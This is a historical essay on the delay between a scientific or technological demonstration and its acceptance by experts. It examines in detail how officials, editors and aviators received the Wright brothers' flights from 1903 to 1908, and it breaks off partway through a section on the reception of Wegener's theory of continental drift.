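# How long experts take to accept breakthroughs that have already been demonstrated

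## What counts as a demonstration, as acceptance and as delay

People who discover or build something new usually have to persuade others that it is real, which can take years even when the evidence is good. The aeroplane is the standard example. Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered machine in December 1903, but most of the world didn't believe it until August 1908, when Wilbur flew before a crowd at Le Mans in France. John Lienhard writes in the University of Houston's *The Hidden Wright Brothers* that the aeroplane "existed for five years before we really knew it was there." The delay is especially odd because many people at the turn of the century had thought the aeroplane inevitable.

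Scholars in several fields study delays like this one. Sociologists ask why scientists resist discoveries, information scientists count the years before other researchers cite a paper, and health researchers measure how long a treatment takes to reach patients. Writers on dangerous technology have a practical reason to be interested, because if experts were slow to recognize what had already been demonstrated, they may be slow again, for instance with artificial intelligence. All of this depends on knowing how long the delays were. Subtracting 1903 from 1908 is the obvious way to measure the Wrights' delay, but a poor one.

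### Where to start the clock

A well-known figure in medicine is that new research takes 17 years, on average, to reach clinical practice. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found that the figure came from three studies that measured different things. Balas and Bohen measured the time from original research to its use in practice. Grant and colleagues followed advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers, so their interval began and ended with a publication. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which averaged 12 years and ranged up to 17. Balas and Bohen reached their total by adding up other people's estimates for single stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere between 17 and 23 years.

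So the agreement on 17 years is close to an accident, which matters because people use the figure in calculations. In one estimate of what Britain gained from its research on heart disease, raising the assumed lag from 10 years to 25 cut the yearly return in better health from 13% to 6%.

The Wrights' five-year delay can vary just as much, depending on which flight counts as the demonstration. The flights at Le Mans came four years and eight months after the first powered flight. Someone who thinks a few short hops on a windy beach proved little might start from the 24-mile flight of October 1905, which shortens the delay to two years and ten months.

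One of the two figures counts from the first claim, the date on which somebody first reported the result in public. The other counts from the decisive evidence, which left little reasonable doubt, by the standards of its time, that the result was real. An acceptance delay runs from the decisive evidence to acceptance by a named group. Time counted from the first claim is also useful, but it needs its own label because it includes any period when a sensible person could still have rejected the result.

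The date of the decisive evidence is the hardest to fix. Choosing whatever evidence finally convinced the specialists makes the delay zero every time, while choosing the earliest evidence that we now know pointed the right way makes nearly everybody look obtuse. The date has to come from an independent standard that falls between these two. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) treats the weight of evidence for a theory and the consensus about it as separate quantities, and warns that gatekeepers who conflate them judge new evidence by how well it fits the existing consensus, which perpetuates the orthodoxy.

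*The Anna Karenina principle* (Bornmann and Marx, 2011) includes among its conditions for a scientific revolution that independent groups obtain data that agree and that later observations confirm predictions. These two conditions might help set the standard for a demonstration, and both leave dated records. A result that only its discoverer has obtained is a claim rather than a demonstration, even if it later proves true.

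Even so, some discoveries can't be given a single date. Bornmann and Marx quote two historians, Kragh and Smith, who hold that most discoveries "cannot be neatly localized in space and time", and the Big Bang is an example. Vesto Slipher reported in 1912 that light from distant nebulae was shifted in wavelength, which astronomers later understood as a sign that galaxies are moving away from us. Edwin Hubble published the relation between their distance and their speed in 1929. Penzias and Wilson found the faint radiation left over from the early universe in 1965, but satellites didn't measure the predicted pattern in that radiation until the 1990s. One could reasonably date the decisive evidence to 1965 or to the 1990s, and the choice changes the estimated delay by about thirty years, so it is more honest to give a range than a single year.

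### Who has to be convinced

The end date is no easier to determine. Scientific acceptance is practically never unanimous, as *Measuring social consensus* points out, and hardly anyone measures it. In practice, a committee, an editor or some other gatekeeper declares the matter closed. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), which discusses how a large group of astronomers should handle its disagreements, argues that a claim of consensus has to specify which propositions people agree on, who agrees, and how much dissent the consensus can tolerate.

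The measured length of a delay depends mostly on what counts as acceptance. Specialists can usually check a result for themselves. Experts in nearby fields mostly can't or don't, and instead judge it by what they learned was possible in their own training. Journalists tend to ask whichever expert they know, and officials may have their own reasons for waiting.

These groups came to believe the Wrights at very different times. When an American investigator's favourable report reached the French Aero Club in December 1905, all but two members stayed sceptical, according to Fred Kelly in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. The chronology in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* shows that the US Army signed a contract for an aeroplane on 10 February 1908, *Scientific American* declared on 23 May that there could be "no further doubt", and the Le Mans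 flight came eleven weeks later. Each of these is a reasonable answer to when people believed the Wrights, but for a different group.

Citation counts are a useful supplement to the testimony of the people involved, but a bad substitute for it. Information scientists speak of "delayed recognition" when researchers ignore a paper for years and then suddenly start citing it, but which papers qualify depends on the rule. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) tested the 1980 paper in which Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, introduced the term. Garfield's own rule allows a delayed paper no more than 10 citations in its first decade. The 1980 paper had 21, so it fails, though 16 of those came from Garfield. A later rule by Anthony van Raan leaves out authors' citations of themselves. Without those, the paper drew 10 citations in 25 years and qualifies easily.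 Citations also record attention, and critics cite a paper as readily as converts do.

Health researchers have found a more workable approach, which is to settle on a few events that leave clear dates. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, began with nearly 200 possible markers between a research proposal and routine treatment and cut them to 11. They preferred markers with an unambiguous date, markers that mattered for understanding the delay, and markers that anyone could look up. For comparing things as unlike as an aeroplane and a mathematical proof, five will do:

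1. First claim: somebody reports the result in public.
2. Decisive evidence: the evidence leaves little reasonable doubt, by the standards of the time.
3. Specialists' acceptance: most of the people who work on the question agree that the result is real.
4. Wider acceptance: experts in nearby fields, the press and the informed public agree too.
5. Official action: a government, army, health body or company changes what it does because of the result.

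Events do not always follow the order the list suggests. The US Army signed its contract before the wider public believed in the aeroplane. Slote Morris and colleagues cite a study of heart attack treatments in which six years passed between a review of the evidence on thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, and a standard recommendation to use them. Over roughly the same era, doctors gave lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

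### Believing the result, believing what follows, and acting

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained in 1968 that colleagues argued about the acceptance of theories as though everyone knew what "acceptance" meant. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* (2017) distinguishes three attitudes a community can take towards a theory. It accepts a theory when it regards it as the best available description of its subject. It uses a theory when it finds it a good enough tool, as electrical engineers use Ohm's law in place of Maxwell's fuller equations. It pursues a theory when it thinks the idea is worth more work, as physicists do with string theory, which they have not accepted. None of these attitudes implies the others. Throughout the 17th century, several astronomers pursued the idea that the Earth circles the Sun, but their field accepted it only towards the end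 of the century.

That scheme fits theories, but a slightly different division is more useful for demonstrations. Accepting the result means agreeing that what was reported happened or is true. Accepting the implication means agreeing on what the result means for what comes next. Official action, the last of the five dates, is conduct rather than belief, so it can happen without either kind of acceptance.

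An expert can accept that a breakthrough happened and still doubt that it will ever be practical. Kelly counts Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, among the first scientists to concede that the Wrights had flown. But in 1907 Bell published a statement that the reported speed, 34 miles an hour, was so dangerous that the aeroplane would always be impractical. More proof of the flights would not have changed his view, because he already believed in them.

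It is harder to tell which belief the US War Department lacked. Wilbur Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer friend in Chicago, attributed the brothers' trouble to army officials' doubts about the implication, namely that an aeroplane could be made practical. Kelly, who later became the brothers' authorised biographer, thought the officials did not believe the brothers had flown. Both could be right about different officials or different years. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A public flight settles whether a machine can fly, but it may not convince a general that an army needs one.

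The army signed a contract two weeks after Wilbur's letter. It agreed to pay $25,000 if the machine passed set tests, which included carrying a passenger for an hour. An army can agree to those terms while privately expecting the inventor to fail, so a signed contract is good evidence of official action but rather weak evidence of belief.

### Forecasts

Accepting an implication partly involves prediction. Discussions of slow experts most often go wrong here, by confusing people who would not believe something that had already happened with people who made bad predictions about something that had not.

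At the Aero-Club de France in 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used the story to show how badly even the best-placed people can judge a technology. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both, suggests they may have hand-picked their cases and points out that the only evidence for this one is Wilbur's own recollection, seven years later, in front of an admiring audience. He may have embellished or misremembered the remark, or made it in frustration after a bad season with the gliders. In another version, the figure is a thousand years. Wilbur also did not publish the prediction or stake anything on it.

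Even if the recollection is exact, the remark was a forecast. In 1901 there was no powered flight for anyone to accept or reject, so the remark isn't evidence of how people receive a demonstration. Predicting in 1902 that flight was decades away was likewise a bad guess. But someone who said in 1907 that nobody had ever flown was wrong about the past, and to explain that mistake we need to know what evidence had reached them and why it failed to persuade them.

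People continue to make forecasts after a demonstration, and some are too optimistic while others are too pessimistic. In an earlier letter to Chanute, dated New Year's Day 1908, Wright noted with some satisfaction that three leading figures in French aviation had predicted two years before that the French would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. That prediction was too optimistic, and it belongs in a history of forecasting.

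A bad forecast can help cause slow acceptance, because an expert who has explained in print why something is impossible has a reason to look for a trick when somebody does it. Even then, one still has to date the delay by other means.

### The claims nobody remembers

Even carefully dated cases can mislead, because we remember the doubted claims that proved true and forget most of those that proved false. Suppose experts dismiss 100 startling claims and are right about 95 of them. A century later, books about stubborn scientists describe the five true claims and the other 95 are forgotten, so readers conclude that experts tend to dismiss true claims.

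Bornmann and Marx call the general problem the "Anna Karenina bias", a term they take from the marketing scholar Steven Shugan. If one looks only at survivors, the features that helped them survive hardly vary, so one can't tell which features mattered. A collection of vindicated discoveries has the same defect. It may show that persistence, or contempt from the establishment, was common among people who turned out to be right, but not whether it was any less common among cranks.

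Long neglect seems to be unusual, judging by one large count. Glänzel and Garfield, whose work Mir and Ausloos describe, examined about half a million papers from the 1980 edition of the citation index and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. By then Garfield had spent two decades collecting examples of delayed recognition and had come to doubt that there was much of a phenomenon to explain. In a 1970 note, he had already disputed the most famous example, the supposed neglect of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. But Bornmann and Marx observe that although many citations are a fair sign of a paper's quality, having few doesn't show that a paper is poor. The count therefore can't distinguish an important paper that nobody ever rediscovered from an unimportant one.

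Hindsight also affects how we judge single cases. The first reports of the Wrights' flights read like proof to someone who knows they flew, but an outsider in January 1904 had to rely on the word of two unknown men and five witnesses on a remote beach in North Carolina. Kelly writes that the War Department had heard from so many inventors of flying machines and perpetual-motion machines that it kept form letters for answering them.

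## Powered flight, 1903 to 1908

On the morning of 17 December 1903, the Wrights made four flights from level sand near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Orville flew the first, which lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet (Lancaster 2026, *The Wright Brothers built this plane*). Wilbur flew the last and longest, which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet according to *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly 1943), a biography that Orville checked in manuscript. Other accounts give 859 or 872 feet. The machine flew into a strong wind, so its ground speed was only about ten miles an hour.

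### The first reports

Most of what the public first read about these flights was false. The brothers wanted the news to come from Dayton, but a telegraph operator in Norfolk, Virginia, tipped off a friend at the *Virginian-Pilot*. The friend wrote the story without speaking to anyone who had seen the machine. On 18 December the paper reported that the Wrights had flown three miles and that the inventor had cried "Eureka". The reporter offered the story to 21 other newspapers, and five bought it. The Associated Press then sent out a short version with most of the same mistakes.

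The Wrights' correction appeared in the *Dayton Evening Herald* on 6 January 1904, and Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reprints part of it. They complained that somebody had dishonestly passed on a private telegram and described four short flights close to the ground. By then the French journal *L'Aérophile* had embellished the Norfolk story further, according to an editor's note on one of Wright's letters. A careful reader in early 1904 therefore had a sensational account that was plainly unreliable and a modest one from the inventors themselves.

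Many readers also didn't understand the reports. The *Dayton Daily News* titled its report "Dayton Boys Emulate Great Santos-Dumont", after Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian who had flown round the Eiffel Tower in a powered balloon. Readers who didn't know the difference between a balloon and a heavier-than-air machine saw nothing new in a flight of 852 feet. Kelly writes that from then on some disbelievers thought the flights hadn't happened, and others thought they didn't matter.

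The news from Kitty Hawk also came at a bad time. Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had tried twice that autumn to launch a full-sized aeroplane from a houseboat on the Potomac, with government money and in front of the press. It crashed into the river both times, the second time just days before the Kitty Hawk flights. According to the University of Houston account, the *Boston Herald* suggested that he try submarines. Between the two attempts Simon Newcomb, the most eminent astronomer in America, argued in a magazine that even a man who managed to fly could never safely stop, because "Once he stops, he falls a dead mass." Newcomb's forecast was poor, but an editor who had read it and had seen Langley's machine sink had some excuse for ignoring a telegram about two bicycle makers.

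### Two years in a cow pasture

In 1904 the Wright brothers moved to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture beside a tram line eight miles from Dayton. At first they worked openly. They wrote to every newspaper in Dayton and Cincinnati to say that they would try to fly on 23 May, and asked only that nobody take photographs or write anything sensational. About a dozen newspapermen came. The wind dropped, the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track without leaving the ground. Two or three of the reporters returned the next day and saw it travel nearly 60 feet, a few feet above the ground. According to Kelly, none of the reporters came back after that.

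By the autumn the Wrights had a catapult that could launch the machine in still air, and on 20 September 1904 they flew a complete circle for the first time. Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies in Medina, Ohio, watched from the field. He published a report on 1 January 1905 in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. Root (1905) asked readers to imagine a locomotive that had left its track and was climbing through the air towards them. He also reported two later flights of four circles each, the longer lasting five minutes and four seconds.

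Root had seen all this under a promise of secrecy. He published only because a letter from the brothers released him just before Christmas, and he wrote that their purpose from beginning to end had been "to avoid publicity". Kelly maintains that the Wrights did not hide their work, and passengers on passing trams could indeed watch from the window. But Root is the better witness on this point, because he was writing at the time, as an admirer, and had no reason to invent a promise of silence.

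Root sent his article to the editor of *Scientific American* with permission to reprint it, and sent another copy when the first went astray. The editor did nothing with it. That looks foolish now, though the account was mixed with moral lessons for the young and a long story about his first velocipede.

In 1905 the brothers rebuilt the machine with better controls, and in September the distances jumped. Kelly gives these figures:

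| Date, 1905 | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | 11⅛ miles | 18 min 9 s |
| 29 September | 12 miles | 19 min 55 s |
| 3 October | 15¼ miles | 25 min 5 s |
| 4 October | 20¾ miles | 33 min 17 s |
| 5 October | 24⅕ miles | 38 min 3 s |

The flight of 5 October circled the field 29 times and ended because the fuel ran out. Amos Stauffer, a farmer cutting corn in the next field, said, "I thought it would never stop." *A Machine of Practical Utility* (American Heritage, 2024) treats this flight, rather than the ones at Kitty Hawk, as the proof that the Wrights had an aeroplane they could fly reliably, over a distance and under full control.

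That same afternoon the *Dayton Daily News* reported that the Wrights were making sensational flights every day, and the *Cincinnati Post* repeated the story the next day. A fair-sized crowd went out to the pasture and found nobody flying. The brothers had planned one more flight, of over an hour, but dropped the plan because they thought spectators might learn too much about how the machine worked. They flew a single circle on 16 October and then, just as the evidence had become really good, stopped flying until 6 May 1908.

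### Twelve weeks at Scientific American

*The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*, published in Scientific American on 13 January 1906, is usually cited as the classic case of experts refusing to believe the Wrights. Some reprints give the year as 1905, which is impossible because the article discusses flights made that September. The writer had read a letter from the Wrights in a Paris motoring paper listing their long flights, and did not believe it. He argued that American newspapers could hardly have missed such flights when an American reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". He added that Langley's model had never flown more than a mile, and that the Wrights would neither offer proof nor fly in public. He also asked why, if the machine worked, they were trying to sell it to France for a million francs before offering it to their own government.

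The Wright brothers had twice offered their airplane to the U.S. government, but the editor couldn't have known this because they were keeping the letters private. Five weeks before the article appeared, one of them had told Octave Chanute that the best course with the War Department correspondence was "complete suppression".

Scientific American had already accepted that the Wrights had flown. In June 1904 it reported that their machine "made a successful flight at Kitty Hawk", and in December 1905 an editorial credited them with a flight of over half a mile. In the article, the editor would not believe that they had gone from half a mile to 24 miles, because the claim rested on their own word and they had something to sell.

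In February he wrote to ask the brothers whether they were really negotiating with the French, and enclosed his own article. They replied, rather stiffly, that they could not see why he wanted further statements from people whose truthfulness he had questioned. But on 12 March they gave the Aero Club of America the names of 17 people who had seen them fly, among them a bank president, a city auditor, two druggists and several plumbers. Scientific American sent each of the 17 a list of eleven questions and received eleven replies. On 7 April, the magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported the long flights as genuine.

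The magazine went from printing doubts to printing its acceptance in twelve weeks, and the acceptance came less than four weeks after the Wrights supplied the names. In December 1906 an editorial called their airplane an "epoch-making invention". The often-quoted statement of May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" came more than two years after the magazine had settled the question by post.

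### What the Army said

The Board of Ordnance and Fortification, the part of the War Department that considered proposals for new weapons, heard from the Wrights in January 1905. They had written to their congressman, Robert Nevin, that they had made 105 flights in 1904 and that their machine was "of a type fitted for practical use" (Wright and Wright, 1905). They offered to sell machines at a contract price or to license the whole invention. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer*, Nevin had promised to take the letter to the Secretary of War himself, but he was away when it came and his staff forwarded it.

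The Board replied that it received many requests for money to develop flying machines and could not grant them, and that a device must first reach "the stage of practical operation without expense to the United States". It added that, judging from the brothers' letter, their machine did not seem to have reached that stage. The Wrights had told the Board that it had, and they had not asked for development money. The reply makes more sense as a standard paragraph sent to inventors than as a judgment on the Wrights' letter.

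Wilbur Wright wrote on 1 June 1905 that "Opportunity" had given "a good clear knock on the War Department door". The brothers had approached the department only once by then, though Kelly quotes the remark as if it summed up the whole year. At Chanute's urging they tried again on 9 October, four days after the 24-mile flight. They offered a machine that the Army need accept only after it had passed its trials, including a flight of at least 25 miles. The reply repeated the earlier paragraph about financial assistance, but also asked for the price, a delivery date and drawings detailed enough to show whether the machine was practicable. On 19 October the brothers explained again that they wanted no assistance, asked what performance the Board required and promised proof "whenever desired". On 24 October the Board resolved that it did not care to set any requirements or take further action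 until somebody produced a machine shown "by actual operation" to fly level and carry an operator.

The Board reasonably asked to see a working machine, but it should then have sent someone to look at one. It never said that flight was impossible. An officer sent to Dayton might not have seen a flight, however, because the Wrights' settled policy was to fly for a buyer only after he had signed a contract, though he would owe nothing if the machine failed.

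The British were more curious, and the brothers' dealings with them show how the policy worked. In November 1905 Colonel Foster, the British military attaché in Washington, asked to watch a flight. The brothers offered to introduce him to witnesses instead. He replied that the War Office already had plenty of descriptions from people who were supposed to have seen aeroplanes fly, and wanted him to see a flight himself. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, had warned in November that any British or French agent who came "will want to see a long flight". The brothers would not fly without an agreement, and after another year of letters the British declined to buy. Kelly suspects that the British only wanted to follow progress.

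Officials in Washington returned to the matter only when influential people pressed them. In May 1906 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge passed on a letter from a cousin in Boston who was interested in flying, and the Board's new president, General Crozier, said he would consider any proposal from the Wrights. The Wrights, still offended, said they would not take the initiative again but would happily convince anyone he sent, and he sent no one. *Letter from Samson W. Fuller to John H. Lorimer* (Fuller, 1907) shows that in January 1907 the Board was still telling a correspondent that its policy on flying machines would not change. That spring a congressman sent President Theodore Roosevelt a clipping about the Wrights from *Scientific American*. Roosevelt's office forwarded it to the Secretary of War, who sent it to the Board, which wrote to the Wrights in Dayton on 11 May.

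After that the difficulty was mostly money. The brothers asked for $100,000, and the Board said it could not spend that much without approval from Congress. Late in 1907 they lowered their price to $25,000. Wilbur appeared before the Board on 5 December, and on 23 December the Army's Signal Corps advertised for bids on terms that only the Wrights could meet. It received forty-one proposals, including one from a man in Chicago who offered an aeroplane for $1,000. By now the newspapers were more skeptical than the Army. The *New York Globe* ridiculed the specification, writing, "Nothing in any way approaching such a machine has ever been constructed." The Army accepted the Wrights' bid on 8 February 1908 and signed the contract two days later.

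### Those who went to Dayton and those who stayed in Paris

The French had paid attention to the Wrights since 1903, when Chanute lectured in Paris on their gliders, and several Frenchmen had built copies. On 30 November 1905 *L'Auto*, a Paris sports daily, printed a letter from the brothers describing their long flights. Frank Lahm, an American businessman in the Aero Club, cabled his brother-in-law in Ohio, Henry Weaver, to verify it. Weaver, who had no idea who the Wrights were, reached Dayton on 3 December. Orville took him to meet three witnesses, a farmer, a druggist and a savings-bank official, and Weaver cabled "Claims completely verified" the same day.

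Most of the Aero Club refused to believe this report at its meeting on 29 December. (Kelly's biography names four believers in the room, two more than his article on the same subject.) The doubters thought Weaver was honest but had been deceived. They asked why the American papers had printed nothing, and who was paying for it all. Several were also certain that a twelve-horsepower engine could not lift a man. Two days later *L'Auto* printed Weaver's letter in full, so anyone in Paris could read what the witnesses had told him.

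Nearly everyone who went to Dayton and asked around came home convinced, although none of them saw the machine fly. A reporter from *L'Auto* went in December 1905. Arnold Fordyce, who worked for a Paris newspaper owner, followed soon after and returned with an option to buy a machine for the French army. In March 1906 the War Ministry sent a commission under Commandant Bonel, who had watched an earlier French machine fail its tests and believed that nothing heavier than air could fly. After meeting the witnesses and seeing photographs, he became the Wrights' keenest supporter. Kelly, the source for this account, is biased, but the commission did recommend the purchase, and the ministry had already deposited 25,000 francs to hold the option. In April, as a quarrel with Germany over Morocco died down, the ministry let the option lapse and forfeited the deposit to the Wrights, two years before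 the US Army signed a contract with them.

Ernest Archdeacon, who had presided at the December meeting, had put up prize money so that Frenchmen would lead the world in flight. In November 1907, after Henri Farman had made a short flight near Paris, Archdeacon told the Aero Club that he "more and more" doubted the Wrights had been first. The notes to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (Chanute, 1908) include a translation of the speech. He called the Wrights' aircraft a "phantom machine" and said that if they wanted credit, they should have dropped their "incomprehensible mysteriousness" and flown in daylight before official observers. Chanute thought him a lightweight but admitted that such talk had an influence. Archdeacon's national pride is obvious in the speech, but his complaint about secrecy was fair.

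The *New York Herald* had less excuse for doubting the brothers. In November 1906 its owner had one of his best reporters sent to Dayton, who wrote accurate articles, parts of which appeared in the paper's Paris edition. Within a week the Paris editors were again writing of scepticism. They also published the editorial that called the brothers "either flyers or liars" and said "It is difficult to fly; it is easy to say 'we have flown.'" Parks (2011), in *Fliers or liars?*, and Lancaster both date the editorial to 10 February 1906. Kelly dates it exactly a year later and says that the same issue carried a letter by Lahm, written after his own visit to Dayton in November 1906. If Kelly is right about the letter, the editorial must have appeared in 1907, after the paper's own reporter had confirmed the brothers' story.

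### Le Mans and Fort Myer

The Wright brothers returned to Kitty Hawk in the spring of 1908 to practise for the flights their contracts required. Several reporters hid in the woods and watched through field glasses. Byron Newton of the *Herald* had arrived a "pronounced skeptic". After watching flights on 11 May, he wrote that he believed everything the brothers had claimed "and much more". The reports made front pages, but a Paris journalist complimented the London *Daily Mail*'s reporter on his imagination, and a magazine returned an article by Newton with the comment that it did not seem to "qualify either as fact or fiction".

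On 8 August Wilbur flew at the Hunaudières racecourse near Le Mans. Archdeacon was in the grandstand, explaining to his neighbours what was wrong with the design. The flight lasted one minute and 45 seconds, less than a twentieth of Wilbur's time in the air on 5 October 1905, but he banked and turned more easily than any French pilot could. The best French pilots were there or came soon afterwards. Louis Blériot, who crossed the English Channel a year later, told a newspaper that the Wright machine was superior to the French ones. Léon Delagrange, another leading flyer, said, "We are beaten." On 11 August *Le Figaro* declared that there was "no doubt".

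Americans took slightly longer to accept the evidence. The *New York Times* did not mention the Le Mans flight the next day, though its front page reported a balloon trip in Ohio. Orville's first flight for the Army, at Fort Myer in Virginia on 3 September, drew fewer than a thousand people and lasted 71 seconds. Thousands came the next day. On 9 September he stayed up for more than an hour, then took up an officer as a passenger. On 17 September a propeller split and the machine dived into the ground, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane accident. The crash put the trials on the front pages, and Kelly dates the end of American disbelief to those two weeks. The Army finished its tests and accepted the machine in August 1909.

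Some of the best anecdotes about how people reacted to the Wrights' flights are hard to trust. A Dayton editor reportedly yawned at the news from Kitty Hawk and said that a flight of 57 minutes might have been worth an item, but Kelly gives no source for the remark. He reports only as hearsay that Newcomb, told of the Fort Myer flights, said that no aeroplane could ever carry a passenger. The city editor who explained that his paper had ignored the Wrights because "we were just plain dumb" was speaking in 1940, more than 30 years later. Kelly also admits to his own mistake. As a young reporter eleven miles from Huffman Prairie, he saw an item about the flights in a country weekly and didn't check it because he was sure it was nonsense.

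### How much of the delay the Wrights chose

Thirty-four months passed between the 24-mile flight and Le Mans, and for nearly 31 of them the Wrights did not fly. They also released little information during that time. They told one correspondent that they had to refuse all requests for photographs because they were not ready to make the details public.

The Wright brothers' patent did not issue until 22 May 1906, and before then anyone who saw how they twisted the wings to turn might copy it. French builders had already been working from their glider designs for years. The brothers were also selling knowledge, not just machines, and in December 1905 Wilbur still hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret". But they kept the machine out of sight for two years after the patent was issued, which makes the later part of their silence a business decision. It may have been a good one, since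 they had contracts in two countries before they showed the machine to anybody, and no rival had caught up.

A public flight in October 1905 would probably have ended the matter, at least in France, where a flight of under two minutes did so in 1908. The main reason to doubt this is that readers still scoffed in May 1908, when professional journalists described what they had seen at Kitty Hawk. Orville later said that "scarcely anyone believed in it until he had actually seen it". That is too strong, because Weaver, Bonel and the editor of *Scientific American* all believed without seeing a flight, after questioning witnesses. The Aero Club's doubters and the US Army did not question the witnesses, although it would have cost only a train ticket or some postage.

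The other causes matter more before October 1905. Langley's failure and the Norfolk story help explain why so few people looked into the first flights, and the Board's long experience of cranks explains its form letters. Fear of ridicule lasted longer. In 1907 German officials told the Wrights that they would buy if they saw the machine fly, but would not sign a contract that might make them a laughing stock. A public flight would have removed that fear too, so most of the delay after October 1905 resulted from the brothers' decision not to give one. The Army's part in the delay is an exception, because the Wrights had offered it proof and it never accepted.

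If the decisive evidence was the flight of 5 October 1905, French aviators took two years and ten months to accept the result. Counting from 31 December 1905, when *L'Auto* published Weaver's interviews with the witnesses, they took two years and seven months. The five dates are these:

1. First claim: 18 December 1903, in the garbled Norfolk story. The Wrights' own account followed on 6 January 1904.
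2. Decisive evidence: 5 October 1905, when Wilbur flew 24 miles. Readers in Paris had Weaver's interviews with witnesses from 31 December 1905, and *Scientific American* published its own inquiry on 7 April 1906.
3. Specialists' acceptance: April 1906 at *Scientific American*, and August 1908 among the French aviators, the largest group then trying to fly.
4. Wider acceptance: August 1908 in France and September 1908 in the United States.
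5. Official action: 10 February 1908, when the US Army signed its contract. The French War Ministry had paid for its option in February 1906.

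## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

The continents move a few centimetres a year. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that they had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart, and most geologists accepted the idea in 1966 and 1967. In popular accounts Wegener, like the Wright brothers, is someone the experts refused to believe. Secrecy can't explain the delay in his case, because he published his evidence, while the Wrights hid their best evidence. Historians still disagree about whether the geologists were stubborn or the evidence wasn't good enough.

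### Wegener's case

Geologists had noticed links between the southern continents well before Wegener. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess knew that a fossil fern called *Glossopteris* turns up in all of them, and he concluded that they had once been one continent, which he named Gondwanaland (O'Hara, *A Brief History of Geology*, 2018). Suess thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled and that parts of the old continent had collapsed to form the ocean floor.

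The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, gives three reasons why that explanation was in doubt by the early 20th century. The folded rocks of the Alps implied an impossible amount of shrinkage, radioactivity turned out to be heating the Earth from within, and gravity measurements showed that mountains and continents float on denser material below, a balance geologists call isostasy. If continents float, they can't sink to become sea floor. Wegener concluded that the continents themselves must have moved, because the fossils required a connection between them and the land in between could not have sunk.

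Wegener set out his argument for continental drift in lectures and short papers in 1912 and in a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, in 1915. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and the rocks match. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the scholarship on the case, describes a long sequence of sediments in South Africa that closely resembles one in Brazil. The two continents share many fossil plants and animals up to a certain age, after which the fossils diverge. Wegener also cited living earthworms as evidence.

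Wegener's evidence from ancient climates is harder to explain away. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia. If the continents were where they are now, the ice would have had to cover a large part of the Southern Hemisphere and reach India, while the north was tropical. If they were joined near the South Pole, a single ice cap could have left all the debris. The arrangement that fitted the coastlines together also put the ice near the pole. In his four-volume history *The Continental Drift Controversy*, the philosopher Henry Frankel thinks this agreement between independent kinds of data was perhaps Wegener's strongest argument.

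Wegener was wrong about how the continents moved. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, and he suggested they might be driven by the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon and by a "pole-fleeing" force, which comes from the Earth's rotation and pushes continents towards the equator. Both forces exist, but they are far too weak to move continents.

Wegener also overestimated the speed of drift. Expeditions to Greenland had measured their longitude at intervals since the 1820s, and the later measurements placed the island further west. Wegener took the difference for real movement and concluded that Greenland was drifting by metres a year, and over some periods by tens of metres. Plates actually average 3 to 10 centimetres a year, according to Oreskes, so his estimate was too high by a factor of a hundred or more. The high speed fit his chronology, in which Europe and North America had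 separated only in the last couple of million years and so must have moved apart quickly.

### The New York symposium

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York, and in 1928 it published a volume of fifteen papers. The organiser, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van der Gracht, supported Wegener, but many of the Americans did not. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago called the hypothesis "foot-loose" and complained that it "takes considerable liberty with our globe" (quoted in Ruse, 1981, *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?*). The best-known line in Chamberlin's paper is that to believe Wegener "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". Conflict with accepted knowledge is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't count against the evidence Wegener had.

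Critics' arguments at the symposium and elsewhere in the 1920s varied in quality, but the critics were right about the forces. Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist, had argued in 1924 that nothing Wegener proposed could push a continent through solid rock. This ruled out Wegener's mechanism, but the lack of a mechanism was a good reason only to be cautious about drift, not to reject it. *Philosophical Interpretations* summarises the historian Rachel Laudan's point that the physics of the day had no room for any mechanism, because it treated the Earth's interior as solid. The same physics was just as hard to reconcile with isostasy, which geologists accepted anyway because the evidence for it was overwhelming. Scandinavia was still rising after losing the weight of its ice sheet, so the material underneath evidently could flow.

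The objection to Wegener's Greenland measurements was correct. The physicist James Trefil notes in a commentary for the American Physical Society that the measurement error was larger than the movement Wegener claimed to find. He also reports that geologists complained that Wegener had misidentified some rocks, and that among so many formations on two continents a few were bound to match by chance. The argument about chance was fair for individual matches, but it became less persuasive as the matches accumulated.

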